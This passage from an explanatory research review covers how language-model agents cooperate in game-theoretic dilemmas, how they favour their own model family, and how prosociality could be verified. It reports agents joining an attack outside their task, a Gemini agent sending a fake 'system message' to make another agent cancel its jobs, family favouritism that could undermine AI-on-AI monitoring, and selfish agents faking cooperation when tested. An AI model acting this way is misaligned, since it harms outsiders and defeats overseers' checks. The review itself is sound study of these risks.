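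R ≥ s × P + (1 − s) × T, which means s ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, this threshold is again 50 per cent. The threshold for homo moralis facing a cooperator is the same, with s in place of k. In two-player games the two equilibrium conditions are identical, so a selfish agent that reasons this way behaves like a Kantian one.

Six of the nine models broadly followed this pattern. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent, above the theoretical threshold. With high reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply at 50 per cent. The models also responded to the payoffs. When mutual cooperation was worth 5 points instead of 2 and the temptation payoff rose to 6, the theoretical threshold fell to 20 per cent, and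 Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated from scores of 10 to 30 per cent upwards.

Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but its cooperation fell to zero as the score rose further. One of its explanations at a score of 100 was that defection was dominant for both players, so two identical reasoners would both defect.

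Some of the variation comes from different readings of the score. In another explanation, Claude Haiku valued cooperation at 1.6 points and defection at 1.4 for a score of 80 per cent. These values follow if a partner that does not match the agent's choice makes the opposite one, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent.

The wording also affected how often some models cooperated. Kundu and colleagues replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the scores, so that 10 per cent different meant the same as 90 per cent similar. Gemini and GPT-5.4 Mini hardly changed, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. With the new wording, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku always defected. In a three-player public goods game, the threshold is still 50 per cent, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates above it.

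This cooperation is not a sign of a prosocial weight. The models' explanations usually mentioned their own points and hardly ever the group's total. Such an agent cooperates with a similar partner because it expects to gain, so it might treat a dissimilar partner badly whatever that partner's intentions.

The score also has to be informative. In further tests, the prompt named the benchmark the score supposedly came from, and two of the ten were coin tosses and die rolls. Of the five models, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, though they still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to real ones.

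Kundu and colleagues then computed actual similarity scores for pairs of models and let them play. When the scores were based on how often two models agreed on moral questions or a personality test, the models recovered about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. They recovered about 2 per cent when the scores were based on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, because their answers differed so much that they defected. When the models rated each other's answers and explanations instead, they found more similarity than the answers alone justified. GPT-5.4 Mini defects whatever the score, so a partner that cooperated because of high similarity on moral questions would get 0 points and GPT-5.4 Mini would get 3.

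### Concern for one's own model family

A model may also care more about agents that resemble it. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) measured how often five models acted as if another agent could be helped or harmed and as if this mattered for its own sake. "Welfare" here means how well the other agent fares, not the sum of payoffs. The researchers used seven realistic work settings instead of matrix games. In one, an agent has just enough server capacity to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent then arrives and can make no progress unless the first gives up places in the queue.

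Claude Opus 4.8 showed such regard in 38 per cent of cases on average, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 in 27 to 32 per cent. Claude and Gemini showed more regard for agents from their own model family, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse than agents from other families. Averaged across settings, a model's treatment of its own family and of others differed by up to 13 percentage points.

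In a procurement task where Claude could give resources to another agent, Cassel and colleagues varied the other agent's model and label separately. Only the label had a significant effect. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8 in 51 per cent of cases, but to Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15 per cent. Claude rarely mentioned the label in its justifications. When it shared with agents labelled Claude, it usually said it did so to maximise efficiency, and when it refused others, it usually said it did so to focus on its own task.

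If labels were accurate, this bias could help cooperative agents in the same way as meeting each other more often, because the benefits of cooperation would go mainly to other cooperators. But a selfish agent can adopt the label, and the cooperation may harm people outside the group. Developers sometimes use one model to check another's work, and the check fails if the two collude. Cassel and colleagues warn that a model that favours its own family could help a misaligned member or overlook what it does. An agent that regards shutdown or monitoring as harmful to another agent may try to prevent them.

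In 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face that was outside their task. The evaluation organisation METR found that agents had joined from "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some had sacrificed their own task scores. A prosocial weight is meant to make an agent give up points for its peers, but here the agents' cooperation harmed outsiders, as cooperation between two sellers harms buyers. It is unclear whether the agents acted out of concern for one another. They may have thought of the whole group as themselves, or their training may have rewarded joint action.

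Cassel and colleagues have not shown that regard for other models leads to collusion, and they had no direct evidence of the models' motives. A model may comfort a distressed agent because it has learned to respond to distress in people. In the monitoring setting, which is most relevant to oversight, Claude's bias towards its own family did not reappear when Cassel and colleagues repeated the test.

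### Rules for selfish agents

Recognition matters less if the rules make cooperation worthwhile for everyone. Tewolde and colleagues compared several such rules in *CoopEval*, using four social dilemmas and six models, each told to maximise its own points. In the unmodified games, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, whether or not it reasoned before answering.

Two of the rules, mediation and contracts, make defection unattractive even in a single round. A mediator can announce that it will cooperate for everyone who delegates to it if all players delegate, and defect for them otherwise. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating directly. If the partner defects, delegating gives the player 1, the same as defecting. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating and does not need to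 know anything about its partner. A contract can require a defector to transfer 2 points to a cooperator. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0.

The other rules rely on future rounds, and after each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another. Under repetition, players keep the same partner, while under reputation they change partners each round and see what the new partner did in the last three rounds. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

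| Rule | Average payoff | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the history of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can each support full cooperation as an equilibrium if another round is likely enough. The large differences therefore come from how the models used the rules. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so a group can still get stuck defecting.

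Reputation worked worst, even though it should help agents recognise a cooperative partner. The models sensibly defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Reputation worked even less well when the models saw more of the past, perhaps because they handled long histories poorly.

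The last column shows the opposite result from the simulations of Willis and colleagues, where selfish strategies took over large groups. Without any rule, competition between models removed what little cooperation there was. With contracts, mediation or repetition, the models that cooperated with each other earned more, so competition made cooperation nearly universal. However, competition only changed the shares of six existing models, and nobody trained a new one to exploit the rules.

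Agents propose and vote on the terms of their contracts, so a contract can stop a partner from defecting and still give that partner most of the gains. Under contracts, the version of Gemini 3 Flash that did not reason earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous. Even good terms cannot cover effort that nobody can verify, so prosocial agents are still useful.

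### Checking prompts and code

The prosociality check that Huang and colleagues propose need not be perfect. Suppose prosocial agents in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game cooperate with partners that pass the check and defect on the rest, and that the check always passes other prosocial agents. If it exposes a selfish agent with probability d, that agent gets 1 point when exposed and 5 when not, so it averages 5 − 4d. This is less than the 3 points that prosocial agents get from each other if d is above 1/2. If each prosocial agent also wrongly rejects one in ten of its own kind, their average falls to 2.89 and d has to be above about 0.53. A check that works slightly more often than not could therefore keep selfish agents from spreading in a mostly prosocial population, although they would still exploit some of their partners.

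Reading a partner's prompt would prove only which instructions it received. Prosocial prompts worked well in Huang and colleagues' games but sometimes backfired in Han and colleagues' games. The same prompt can also have a different effect after fine-tuning or when a later message contradicts it. A check would therefore have to cover the model, its training and all its other input. It would also have to apply to the agent that actually plays, because the owner could otherwise show one prompt and run another.

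A displayed preference or identity is much easier to fake. In the procurement task, a false label more than tripled the help an agent received from Claude. Random numbers presented as similarity scores also had an effect. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate agents with fabricated scores, and they advise against relying on scores that can't be verified. Agents also invent signals without being asked. In the server experiment of Cassel and colleagues, a Gemini agent tried to free space in the queue by sending a Kimi agent a false "system message" saying that the simulation had ended and instructing it to run a command that would cancel its jobs. The agents generally recognised such messages as fakes, but a plausible statement of good intentions contains no command that could reveal it as false.

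A selfish agent can fake prosociality in a test game almost as easily as in a statement. Suppose it knows it is being tested. If the points do not count, it loses nothing by cooperating. If they count, it gives up 2 points by cooperating with a cooperator instead of exploiting it, but passing the test can later gain it 4, the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a partner and for mutual defection. A test reveals selfishness only if a selfish agent must give up more to pass than it can gain afterwards, or if it cannot tell the test from real play.

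Code offers stronger proof when it is simple enough to check. For example, a program can compare its partner's code with its own, cooperate if the two are identical and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program get 3 points each, and no other program can exploit either of them. An owner who knows that the partner runs this program does best by submitting the same one, even if the owner cares only about points. The code then works as a commitment, much like a contract. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), cited by Kundu and colleagues, studied a less rigid version in which agents submit policies that respond to a measure of how different the two policies are.

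LLM agents do not fit this scheme well. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Outsiders could in principle confirm that these match, but they cannot read a preference from billions of parameters. A match would also prove only that two agents are alike, not that they would cooperate. In the experiment on similarity scores, for example, two copies of GPT-5.4 Mini would both have defected.

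Verification can harm a prosocial agent if it only confirms to a selfish partner that defecting is safe. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent benefits from disclosure only if it discloses a credible rule to defect against any partner who fails the check.
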